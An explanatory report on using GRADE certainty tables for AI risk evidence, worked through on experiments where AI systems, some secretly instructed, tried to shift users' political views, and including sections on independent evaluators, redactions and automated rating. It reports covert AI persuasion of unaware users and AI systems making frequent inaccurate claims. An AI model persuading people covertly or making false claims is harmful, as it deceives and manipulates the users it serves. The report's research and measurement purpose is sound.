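Large randomised experiments on persuasion by AI systems provide enough evidence to fill in a summary-of-findings table. The table below summarises the evidence on whether conversation with an AI system instructed to persuade, compared with no persuasive conversation, changes people's political views and behaviour. The choice of rows, the ratings and the reasons for them are this report's own; the researchers did not use GRADE.

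### The experiments behind the rows

Three of the projects have the same first author, Kobi Hackenburg of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

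In the second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with members of the public, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. In the third project, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation could get people to sign real petitions with their name and email address.

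A separate team studied persuasion that users don't know about (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After a month, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the views of 1,422 of these voters on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted. The rest kept the ordinary chatbot, and 632 of them were due to have one openly persuasive conversation on the same policy at the end of the eight weeks.

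Velez and colleagues measured views on a scale from 1 to 5, so the table converts their American results to the 0 to 100 scale used in the 2025 experiments and the contest with experts. The open conversation moved people's views by 0.49 on the five-point scale, which is about 12% of its range, or 12 points out of 100. The covert instructions moved them by about 0.05, or 1.2 points out of 100.

The table treats an effect of less than 1 point in 100, or 1 person in 100, as trivial. The threshold is 1 because some elections are decided by about that much. Effects from 1 to 5 count as small and those from 5 to 20 as moderate. These cut-offs were chosen after the results were known, which is a weakness of the example.

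### The table

- **People:** adults in the UK and the US, nearly all of them paid participants
- **Intervention:** text conversation with an AI system instructed to persuade
- **Comparison:** a neutral AI conversation, an ordinary chatbot or no conversation
- **Dates:** experiments from December 2024 to October 2026

| Outcome | Evidence | Effect (95% CI) | Certainty | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
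| Views straight after an open conversation | 7 experiments, about 82,000 people | 9 to 14 points out of 100 towards the AI system's side | Moderate, because paid volunteers discussed policies on which opinions shift fairly easily | An open conversation probably shifts views on a policy, by about 9 to 14 points out of 100 |
| Views 1 to 10 months after an open conversation | 4 experiments, with 2,782 people at the last follow-up | About 3 points after 1 month; 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) after 5 to 10 months | Low, for the same reason and because the later interval includes a trivial effect and many people did not return | An open conversation may still shift views slightly months later, by about 2 points out of 100 |
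| Views after eight weeks of covert persuasion | 1 experiment, 2,566 people | 1.2 points (0.0 to 2.4); 1 more person per 100 on the chatbot's side (1.6 fewer to 3.7 more) | Low, because the interval includes no effect and the chatbot argued cautiously about a single policy | Covert persuasion may shift views slightly, by about 1 point out of 100 |
| Petitions signed | 2 experiments, 17,950 responses | 12.8 more signatures per 100 people in one, 19.7 more in the other | Moderate, because researchers offered the petition straight after a paid conversation | A persuasive conversation probably increases signing, by about 13 to 20 people in every 100 |
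| Inaccurate claims by the AI system | 3 experiments, 466,769 claims | 19 per 100 claims (no comparison) | Low, because an AI model did the grading and the systems date from 2025 or earlier | About 1 in 5 of the claims that people hear may be inaccurate |
| Votes cast | – | – | – | None of these experiments measured votes |

The table puts the numbers and the reasons for each rating in the cells, based on the findings about what readers miss. It omits the usual column for results without the intervention because the papers present their main findings as differences between groups. The row for inaccurate claims gives a single rate with no comparison because people in the control groups heard no persuasive claims about the issue.

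The figure of 82,000 people covers everyone in the experiments on views, including some who read a fixed message or talked with a human.

### The profile for two of the rows

| | Straight after an open conversation | After eight weeks of covert persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 7 randomised experiments, starting at high | 1 randomised experiment, starting at high |
| Risk of bias | Not serious. In the UK experiments, no more than 5% of people left between assignment and the final questions. | Not serious. About 19% missed the final survey, with almost no difference between groups. |
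| Inconsistency | Not serious. Estimates range from 9 to 14 points, and differences in models and instructions explain much of the spread. | Not serious |
| Indirectness | Serious, down one level. Participants were paid volunteers, and researchers chose several of the policies because opinions on them could move. | Serious, down one level. The chatbot could mention one little-discussed policy briefly, once per conversation. A company could push harder or choose other topics. |
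| Imprecision | Not serious | Serious, down one level. The interval runs from no effect to 2.4 points, and the smallest important effect is 1 point. |
| Publication bias | Undetected. All the teams registered their plans in advance. | Undetected. The team registered its plan in advance. |
| Certainty | Moderate | Low |

The judgment on imprecision in the first column needs some justification, because the 2025 paper's main text gives no interval for its average effect of 9.4 points. But the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of only 1.25 points between two models' effects (p = 0.004), so chance is unlikely to have moved the average by much.

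A critic could also object that participants were telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since people who have spent nine minutes hearing arguments for a policy can easily guess what the next question is for. Hackenburg and colleagues answer that such politeness would not last for months. That is a fair reply only for the part of the effect that lasted, which was less than half.

The judgment on inconsistency depends on which experiments the row includes. In the second petition experiment, conversation raised support for the petition's aim by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation about basic income. The row leaves out the petition experiments because their AI systems had instructions to get a signature, which is a different intervention. A rater who included them would report a wider range of effects and might lower the certainty rating by one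 level.

Indirectness is the main reason for doubt. Velez and colleagues picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and the debaters in the contest with experts voted for the policies they expected to argue most persuasively. People hold firmer views on presidential candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment before the 2024 US election in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points.

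The row also covers only people who have had the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to receive the message. Outside such experiments, people may seldom receive it. Only 0.7% of the conversations with the chatbot built by Velez and colleagues were about the 2026 midterm elections, although the experiment ran from August to early October of that year.

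### Months later

Two follow-ups support the second row. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The same version of the model had an immediate effect of about 8.6 points, so a little over 3 points would have remained.

For the contest with experts, the researchers followed up with participants 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who responded, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The interval for the later effect, 0.4 to 3.3, excludes zero but includes effects below the 1-point cut-off. About three in ten of the original participants did not respond, and the researchers had not preregistered the analysis. Neither of these concerns alone would justify lowering the certainty rating by a full level, but together with the interval they do.

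Velez and colleagues recorded a similar decline in a pilot. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had secret instructions to defend it. Compared with a chatbot that gave both sides, it moved views by 0.17 standard deviations during the pilot, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks, when the difference could easily have been chance. The row excludes the pilot because the persuasion was hidden, but the results make a large, lasting effect from one conversation less likely.

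Nobody knows yet whether the covert effect on views about basic income lasted. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the effect in the first was so small.

### Petitions and false claims

The petition row has no confidence intervals because the paper's text gives none, but a rough calculation shows that they can't be wide. The control group had about 1,600 people in the first experiment and 2,000 in the second, and several times as many had a persuasive conversation. With groups that large, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages is at most about 3 points, and both effects are far larger than that.

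The rating is moderate because the circumstances were favourable. Participants saw the petition immediately after a seven-minute conversation about child poverty or nuclear weapons and could sign it in a few clicks. A campaign would have to find people willing to have that conversation, and many of the actions it wants, such as voting or giving up an evening, take more effort. Increased donations can also be a one-off. In the contest with experts, people who had talked with an AI system gave more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the control group, but the researchers detected no effect when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later.

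The starting level for the row on inaccurate claims is high, as it is for other rates. The first downgrade is for risk of bias. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search score every claim from 0 to 100, and they counted anything above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also scored a sample of 198 messages, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's. The model and the fact-checkers therefore ranked the messages in a similar order, but the model could still be too lenient. If it had scored every message 20 points higher than the fact-checkers did, the correlation would be the same, but many more claims would count as accurate.

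The second downgrade is for indirectness, because all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o and the newest systems in the experiments are now more than a year and a half old. In the later contest with experts, some AI systems made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones. A panel that had those results for each model could replace the single row with one row per system.

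The row doesn't show how many of the false claims people believed. This gap is worrying because participants in the contest with experts could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05.

### A rating that others could dispute

Many reasonable raters would disagree with the "low" for covert persuasion. The disagreement starts with the cut-off. Someone who thinks that a shift of less than 5 points is too small for a government to act on would notice that the upper limits, 2.4 points on the scale and 3.7 people per 100, are both below that. For this rater the estimate is precise enough, and the row loses only one level, for indirectness. The results would then read as follows:

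| Smallest important effect | Imprecision | Certainty | Plain-language statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Serious | Low | Covert persuasion may shift views slightly |
| 5 points | Not serious | Moderate | Covert persuasion probably makes little to no difference to views |

A journalist would write a different story from each sentence, even though the data are identical and neither rater has broken a GRADE rule. The lower cut-off suits a chatbot with a huge audience better. If 10 million people used it, a shift of 1 in 100 would be 100,000 people. The higher cut-off might suit a regulator who has to decide which of many influences on voters to investigate first.

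Raters could also disagree about indirectness. This was the most realistic experiment in the table, since people used the chatbot for their own purposes over many weeks, but some features made persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary life. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen a mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page for everyone. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention.

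Other features made persuasion harder. The instructions allowed one or two sentences of argument at a time, and the team did not train the models to be persuasive. A company willing to take more risk could allow longer arguments and train its models to persuade. A rater could decide that these opposing considerations cancel out and leave the certainty rating unchanged. The argument for lowering it by one level is that nobody knows whether they cancel out.

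The 1.2-point result is an average over everyone whose chatbot had the hidden instructions, including people who never saw an argument about basic income. Velez and colleagues estimate that those who did see one moved about twice as much. As with the invitation to bowel cancer screening, the average over everyone is more useful to a government.

### The empty row

Voting is the outcome that most worries people about political persuasion, and the row for it is empty. The closest evidence is on voting intentions. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned people to talk with an AI system that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election, then asked how they would vote if the election happened that day. The table gives the difference between people whose AI system supported the candidate and people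 whose AI system supported the rival:

| Election | Candidate | More people who would vote for the candidate, per 100 (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| US, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

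A panel could turn these into a row called "Votes cast, as inferred from voting intentions", but the row would have two serious problems. First, both groups talked with a persuasive AI system, so a gap of 8 people per 100 could mean that each system moved 4 in its own direction. The main table compares persuasion with no persuasion, and the gap probably overstates that effect. Second, an intention stated minutes after a conversation is a surrogate for a vote that may be weeks away. Nature Asia's summary of the work adds that participants knew the AI system would try to persuade them, so the effects might not carry over to a real campaign.

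The petition experiments give some reason for caution about using the first row, on changes of view, as a surrogate for votes. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the effect on support for a petition had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effect on signing it. Instructions to provide information about the issue changed views most, but they were the least effective of eight strategies at getting signatures.

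Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that effects on attitudes and on behaviour are uncorrelated, but 15 data points are too few to support that. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a fairly strong link remains possible. Still, a panel can't assume that effects on views predict effects on votes when the best test of that idea found no evidence of a correlation.

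In one study, Ash, Galletta and Opocher did ask people about their voting in a real election. They gave some Californians a chatbot called BallotBot, which answered questions about the state's 2024 ballot measures using the official voter guide, and gave others a digital version of the guide. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether or how people said they had voted. But BallotBot was meant to inform people, not persuade them, so its results belong in a different table.

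### Why canvassers need a second table

In the contest with experts, AI systems were also more persuasive than professional canvassers, a result newspapers are likely to quote. It doesn't fit in the main table because the comparison is different. AI systems moved views by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did, and the canvassers also moved them. A reader who found 5.9 in a column headed "compared with no persuasive conversation" would underestimate the AI systems' effect by more than half.

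The two comparisons also serve different decisions. A government considering whether to restrict persuasive chatbots altogether needs the first. One that expects campaigns to replace their canvassers with chatbots needs the second, because voters would have heard from a canvasser anyway. One row of that table could look like this:

| Outcome and evidence | Canvassers | AI systems | Difference (95% CI) | Certainty | What happens |
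|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views straight after a text conversation (1 experiment, including 975 conversations with 19 canvassers) | 6.9 points out of 100 | 12.8 points out of 100 | 5.9 points more (4.3 to 7.5) | Moderate, because the canvassers all came from one UK firm and talked with paid volunteers | When both persuade by text, AI systems probably shift views more than professional canvassers do, by about 6 points out of 100 |

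The words "by text" matter because, in the same project, the AI systems sent almost 300 words in under a second, while champion debaters took about 95 seconds to send a 54-word reply. When the researchers slowed an AI system down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it did no better than coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

A canvasser on a doorstep can say 54 words in less than half a minute and can see the other person's face. If the table covered in-person canvassing, the rating should go down another level for indirectness, to low, because the advantage could be smaller or absent there.

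The project's result on donations shows why the second table should print differences as well as ratios. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. But the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5p to 11.6p, and dividing AI's 21.3p by those two figures gives ratios of about 14 and less than 2. The difference between AI and the canvassers, 14.7p (11.3p to 18.1p), is estimated much more precisely.

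### What the table made visible and what it left out

The table has separate rows for two kinds of persuasion whose results can seem contradictory when the papers are read on their own. One group of researchers reports that AI systems out-persuade champion debaters in arranged conversations, while another reports that eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a general assistant has little effect. The table also shows the effect's initial size next to how much it later faded. The 2025 paper describes the result after one month as "durable changes in attitudes", which is accurate for that period but would mislead a reader who never saw the later follow-up.

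The rows don't show which kind of persuasion would do more harm, because they leave out how many people each would reach. In the experiment on basic income, 21 more people in every 100 (17 to 25) took the chatbot's side with the open conversation, and about 1 more did with the covert instructions. The open figure applies only to people who had the conversation. If a company could get only 1 in 50 of its users to have one, it would win over about 4 people in every 1,000 users, compared with about 10 for the covert approach. The two would be equal if roughly 1 user in 20 had the conversation. The covert effect could be zero, but the arithmetic shows why a panel should put exposure in the comments.

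The table's largest omission is an explanation of why AI systems persuade. In the 2025 experiments, the amount of information in a conversation predicted its effect better than theories of rhetoric did. Personal details about the user added less than half a point on average, despite widespread fears about personalised messages. Extra training and better instructions had much larger effects, increasing persuasiveness by up to 51% and 27% respectively. These results would be more useful to a regulator who wanted to limit persuasion than any row in the table.

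The same experiments suggest a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy that the averages do not show. A typical conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one false claim. Conversations in the most persuasive set-ups contained 22.1, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims. A model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that was not, so the false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

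The table also omits the drawbacks of covert persuasion for a company that tries it. Even with such cautious instructions, users in the covert group were slightly more likely than others to call the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. That could discourage a company from pushing harder, unless its users had no alternative.

Finally, the table has no row for benefits. People in the contest with experts felt that they had learned more from the AI systems than from the canvassers, and BallotBot helped voters answer detailed questions about the measures on their ballot. But people's sense of having learned something is poor evidence that they did when they can't spot false claims. A fair table would need a row for what people knew about the issue afterwards, measured with a test.

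## Putting the tables into a report and keeping them current

A summary-of-findings table covers one question. A full AI risk report would need several tables, plus lists and ordinary text for claims that don't fit in a table. Its publisher would also have to decide who rates the evidence and what to do when a new model makes a row out of date.

### The layers of the report

DECIDE, a European Union project that ran from 2011 to 2015, tested ways of presenting medical guidelines to doctors, policymakers and the public. Readers wanted information in layers, with the most important first, and many didn't want to go past the first layer. In an AI risk report, the layers could be a one-page summary, then the tables and text for each question, then the evidence profiles. The layered summaries in the Kenyan trial did not improve understanding, so the main reason to use layers is that people are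 more likely to read them.

When patients tested a Scottish booklet on glaucoma, they found a short contents page with questions as headings clear, according to DECIDE's summary of its work with the public. They also wanted the booklet to flag important topics that it didn't cover. A contents page for an AI risk report might look like this:

| Part | Format | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| What did we find? | One-page summary | 1 |
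| What does this report leave out? | Text | 2 |
| Do conversations with AI systems change political views? | Summary-of-findings table and text | 3–5 |
| Do chatbots that write in a bank's name increase fraud? | Summary-of-findings table and text | 6–8 |
| Does relying on AI tools weaken critical thinking? | Summary-of-findings table and text | 9–11 |
| How often do AI agents delete files without permission? | Event-rate table | 12–13 |
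| What can AI systems do? | List of demonstrations | 14–17 |
| Could AI help someone carry out a biological attack? | Empty row, surrogate rows and the argument in prose | 18–21 |
| How might AI affect jobs by 2030? | Table of modelled forecasts and text | 22–24 |
| What has changed since the last edition? | List of new, revised and lapsed rows | 25 |
| Appendices | Evidence profiles, search methods, outcome scores, raters' interests | 26–80 |

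The summary page should draw on all of these parts, not just the standard tables. Three of its entries could be:

- A conversation with a persuasive AI system probably shifts views on a policy, by about 9 to 14 points out of 100.
- None of the experiments measured whether such conversations change votes.
- No study can directly measure whether AI makes a deadly biological attack more likely. Page 18 explains the reasons for concern.

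A report on a website could let readers choose how much detail to see. The DECIDE project built an interactive summary-of-findings table that shows very little information at first. Readers can add or hide outcomes, view results as numbers, words or graphics, and open explanations that replace the footnotes.

DECIDE compared this interactive table with static ones in an online trial with 2,194 members of the Scottish public. About 52% of people with the interactive table correctly answered questions about the size of the benefits, compared with 50% of those with a static table that included the absolute effect. For harms, more people answered correctly with the static table (70%) than with the interactive one (63%). When the static table left out the absolute effect, only 1% got the benefits right. The group sizes in the project's final report add up to more than 2,194, so these percentages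 may not be exact. Even so, including the absolute effect seems to matter far more than making the table interactive.

Interactive tables also carry a risk for AI reports, because the producer decides which outcomes readers see first. A developer could display the benefits but hide the harms until a reader clicks to expand them. The publisher should therefore show every critical outcome by default.

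### Who rates the evidence

A developer knows its models best and holds most of the evidence, but it has a commercial interest in the result. An outside body has less of a stake in the result, but it can rate only the evidence the developer lets it see.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It wants evaluators to be experts in testing advanced models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

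For the first large assessment of this kind, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

An outside body can also apply one standard to several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

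It is probably best for the developer to supply the data and an outside body to choose the outcomes and rate the certainty. The developer could then add its own rating where it disagrees. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a review by Claude. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it can't replace an outside rater, because Anthropic trained Claude.

### One rating or two

Most medical panels discuss their differences and publish one rating. This keeps the table simple, but a reader can't tell whether everyone agreed or the vote was five to four. DECIDE's online tool for guideline panels lets members vote on each judgment, so an AI risk panel that used it could easily publish the vote counts.

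If a disagreement remains after discussion, the table should give both ratings. In the invented case about bank messages, the certainty cell could read, "Moderate. The developer rates this low because its newest model adds a fraud warning that no experiment tested." Readers can then judge the objection, and researchers know what to test next. A rating of "low to moderate" would hide the reason for the disagreement, and GRADE has no such level.

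A developer could abuse this arrangement by disputing every harm. The publisher can limit this by requiring the developer to name a ground for downgrading in each dissent and give evidence for it. The outside body's rating should come first, and the plain-language statement should be based on it.

Some disagreements are about thresholds rather than evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A single table cell reading "low risk, both agree" would omit the judgment about the threshold, which is the more useful half of the review.

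### Evidence that the publisher can't print

Some evidence could help an attacker or a competitor. If the panel simply drops it, readers will think that it doesn't exist.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

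A GRADE table could do the same within a row. Here is an invented example, turned on its side:

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Steps in a hazardous laboratory procedure that novices complete |
| Evidence | 2 randomised experiments, 310 people |
| Effect | Withheld, because the figures would show where the model helps most |
| Who has seen the results | Two outside raters and a government institute |
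| Certainty, all evidence | Moderate |
| Certainty, public evidence only | Very low |
| What happens | Access to the model probably increases the number of steps that novices complete |

The difference between the two ratings shows how much readers have to take on trust. If both were moderate, the secret evidence would hardly matter. Here the conclusion depends almost entirely on that evidence, so readers need to know who checked it.

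A publisher can't always describe redacted evidence. METR notes that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. In such cases, the publisher could state at the front of the report how many table rows depend on evidence it can't describe.

If a developer can veto reviews, the public may see only those the developer was willing to accept. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions, which is reassuring about that review. Before a panel sees the evidence, it should get the right to publish its ratings and to disclose any redactions.

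### When a new model appears

Every table needs dates and model names in its header, for example, "Models released January to March 2026. Last search 1 November 2026. Next review due 1 May 2027."

An AI risk table could be out of date within months, so traditional medical guidelines are a poor model for how often to update one. CICER's *Retiring a clinical guideline* (2025), a review by an Irish centre that supports guideline developers, found that most of the 16 handbooks it examined call for a decision on whether to update or retire a guideline after about five to ten years.

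Living systematic reviews, which researchers update continually, are a better model. The protocol for one on an eye disease, *Comparative effects of treatments for geographic atrophy secondary to age-related macular degeneration*, calls for an update every six months. It also requires the last search to be no more than three months old at publication and states the conditions under which the team would retire the review.

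Different rows will go out of date at different speeds, so each should have its own review date. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council gives similar advice on individual recommendations in *Updating* (2024). It tells guideline groups to decide in advance what would make them review or change each one. For an AI table, the panel could update a row when a new study would change its certainty rating or move the effect across a cut-off. It could mark a row as lapsed when:

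- the review date passes without a new search
- most users have moved to models that none of the studies tested, and nobody has checked whether the result still holds
- somebody finds a reliable way around the safeguard that the row describes.

Once a row has lapsed, the panel should remove it from the summary page but keep its numbers, since the finding may still be correct for the old models. The sentence should be put in the past tense: "Chatbots from early 2026 probably increased the number of people who gave away bank details."

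Researchers could often keep a row current by repeating a small part of the original experiment with the new model. Suppose the panel wants to know whether a new model still shifts political views by 9 to 14 points out of 100. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 1,100 people split into two equal groups would be enough to estimate the effect to within about 3 points. That is a tiny fraction of the number in the 2025 experiments. A result near 12 would support renewing the row, while a result near 25 would mean a new row is needed.

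Experience with living reviews suggests that panels will struggle to keep their tables current. Schünemann (2023) reported in conference slides that only 32 of 76 living reviews had been updated more than once. *Compliance with existing standards* (Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues) found that 6 of 23 Cochrane living reviews followed all of Cochrane's guidance on conducting them, and that none of the 23 sampled from elsewhere did. If the table includes a review date, readers can see when it is overdue for review, even if the panel has run out of money.

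A panel doesn't need to publish a new edition after every search. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) followed six pilot projects. Some published a monthly note with the search date and the number of new studies, and republished the full review only if its conclusions changed. An AI panel's note could be as short as "Searched 1 December: two new studies, no change to any rating."

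Old versions should stay available. When METR (2026) updated its review of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both versions, with an appendix on how they differed. DECIDE's database would make tables easier to update, because it stores each number separately and rebuilds the evidence profile on request. A panel could correct one baseline risk in the database and regenerate every table that uses it.

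### What automation can do

Software can already produce certainty ratings, and researchers have compared them with human ones:

| Test | Ratings that matched the human ones |
|---|---|
| URSE, 115 Cochrane reviews | 63.2% |
| GUIDE without experts, 12 sets of evidence on eye disease | 68.8% |
| GUIDE with experts, the same 12 sets | 86.1% |

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, which applies an adapted version of GRADE to randomised trials. Its kappa was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. URSE was 97% accurate at judging whether there were enough participants and 73% accurate on risk of bias. The researchers advise against full automation.

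In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which AI agents search for studies, extract the data and rate the certainty of the evidence, and a specialist settles their disagreements. They compared the ratings with those in guidelines from NICE, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. The version without experts also had only one agent for each task, so experts may not account for all of the 17-point gap between the two versions. The mistakes made without experts often involved missing information. For example, that version would record a low risk of bias because the description of how a trial assigned patients included the word "sealed", although the paper left out details that an expert would have looked for.

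Other systems are also weak at assessing risk of bias. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, four models, including ChatGPT o3 and Grok 3, had kappas of only 0.06 to 0.13 with the newer of two standard tools. Today's best models may do considerably better.

The results of the newest test look better, but the standard was easy to meet. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) gave four AI agents 65 questions from recent Cochrane reviews. In at least 96% of runs, the agent's certainty rating was within one level of Cochrane's on a four-level scale. An agent that always answered "moderate" would have met that standard on 55 of the 65 questions.

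The agents had more trouble with the plain-language statement. Its wording did not match the certainty of the evidence in 19% to 33% of runs, usually because it was too strong, such as "makes little or no difference" for low-certainty evidence. In an AI risk report, that mistake could lead to a claim of safety based on a weak study.

The agents could also usually find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusions. When Gumus hid the reviews, average scores fell from 0.84–0.90 to 0.32–0.57, partly because many runs ended before the agent had answered. AI risk panels will seldom have a published GRADE review to copy, so the lower scores are probably the better guide for them. But the agents were open-weight models running on a laptop, and stronger models might score higher.

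*AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, the GRADE Working Group's own tool, which is still in development. It applies written decision rules under human oversight, and the team plans to add generative AI later. The group is still evaluating the first version and has not formally approved it. The rules cover the effects of interventions, so GRADErater would not suit rows on how often incidents occur. A post on the EBHC Conference website describes work on another tool, for Core GRADE.

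None of these tests used evidence about AI risk. A panel could use software as an additional rater and investigate any difference from the human ratings, but a person should make the final decision. If the software runs on a model from a company under assessment, the panel should disclose that as it would any other conflict of interest.

### How much work it would take

Published figures for the time medical reviews take vary widely. Bullers, Howard and colleagues cite an estimate by Allen and Olkin that a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, takes 1,139 hours on average, with a range of 25 to 2,518. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (2017) reports that 195 reviews took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication, with five authors each.

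A recent case was much quicker. Lin and colleagues had one team update a guideline question on lens implants without GUIDE. The work took 138 hours, not counting three days of committee meetings:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Screening titles and abstracts | 33 |
| Reading full papers | 21 |
| Extracting and combining data | 76 |
| Rating the evidence | 8 |

If each question took 138 hours, an AI risk report with six questions would take one person about half a year, assuming 1,700 working hours per person per year. At 1,139 hours per question, it would take about four people a year. The higher figure is safer for planning a first edition, since the panel would have to define its outcomes and work out how to apply GRADE to unfamiliar evidence.

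Updates would add to this. The author teams that Millard and colleagues followed spent between 5 minutes and 32 hours a month on each review. At 32 hours a month each, six questions would need more than one full-time person.

Rating took only 6% of the 138 hours, so automating it would save little time. Automating searching and data extraction would save more. With GUIDE, the whole update took 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of experts' time, and led to a similar recommendation. But that update covered only one question. Across 20 sets of evidence from other branches of medicine, GUIDE extracted only 79% of numerical data correctly, so a person would still need to check every figure in the effect columns.

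### A checklist for a finished table

1. Does the header name the people, the two conditions and the model versions, and give the date of the last search?
2. Did the panel choose the outcomes before it saw the results, and do they include benefits as well as harms?
3. Does every critical outcome have a row, even if nobody has studied it?
4. Does each effect row give both risks, the difference between them and an interval, and is there a source for the baseline?
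5. If a row relies on a benchmark or another surrogate, does its title name the outcome that matters?
6. Does each rating come with a reason specific enough for a critic to dispute?
7. Does the sentence match the rating, with "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low?
8. Who rated the evidence, who paid them, and could the developer veto or redact the result?
9. Does the table mark disputed ratings and withheld evidence in the rows they affect?
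10. Has the review date passed, or have most people moved to a newer model?
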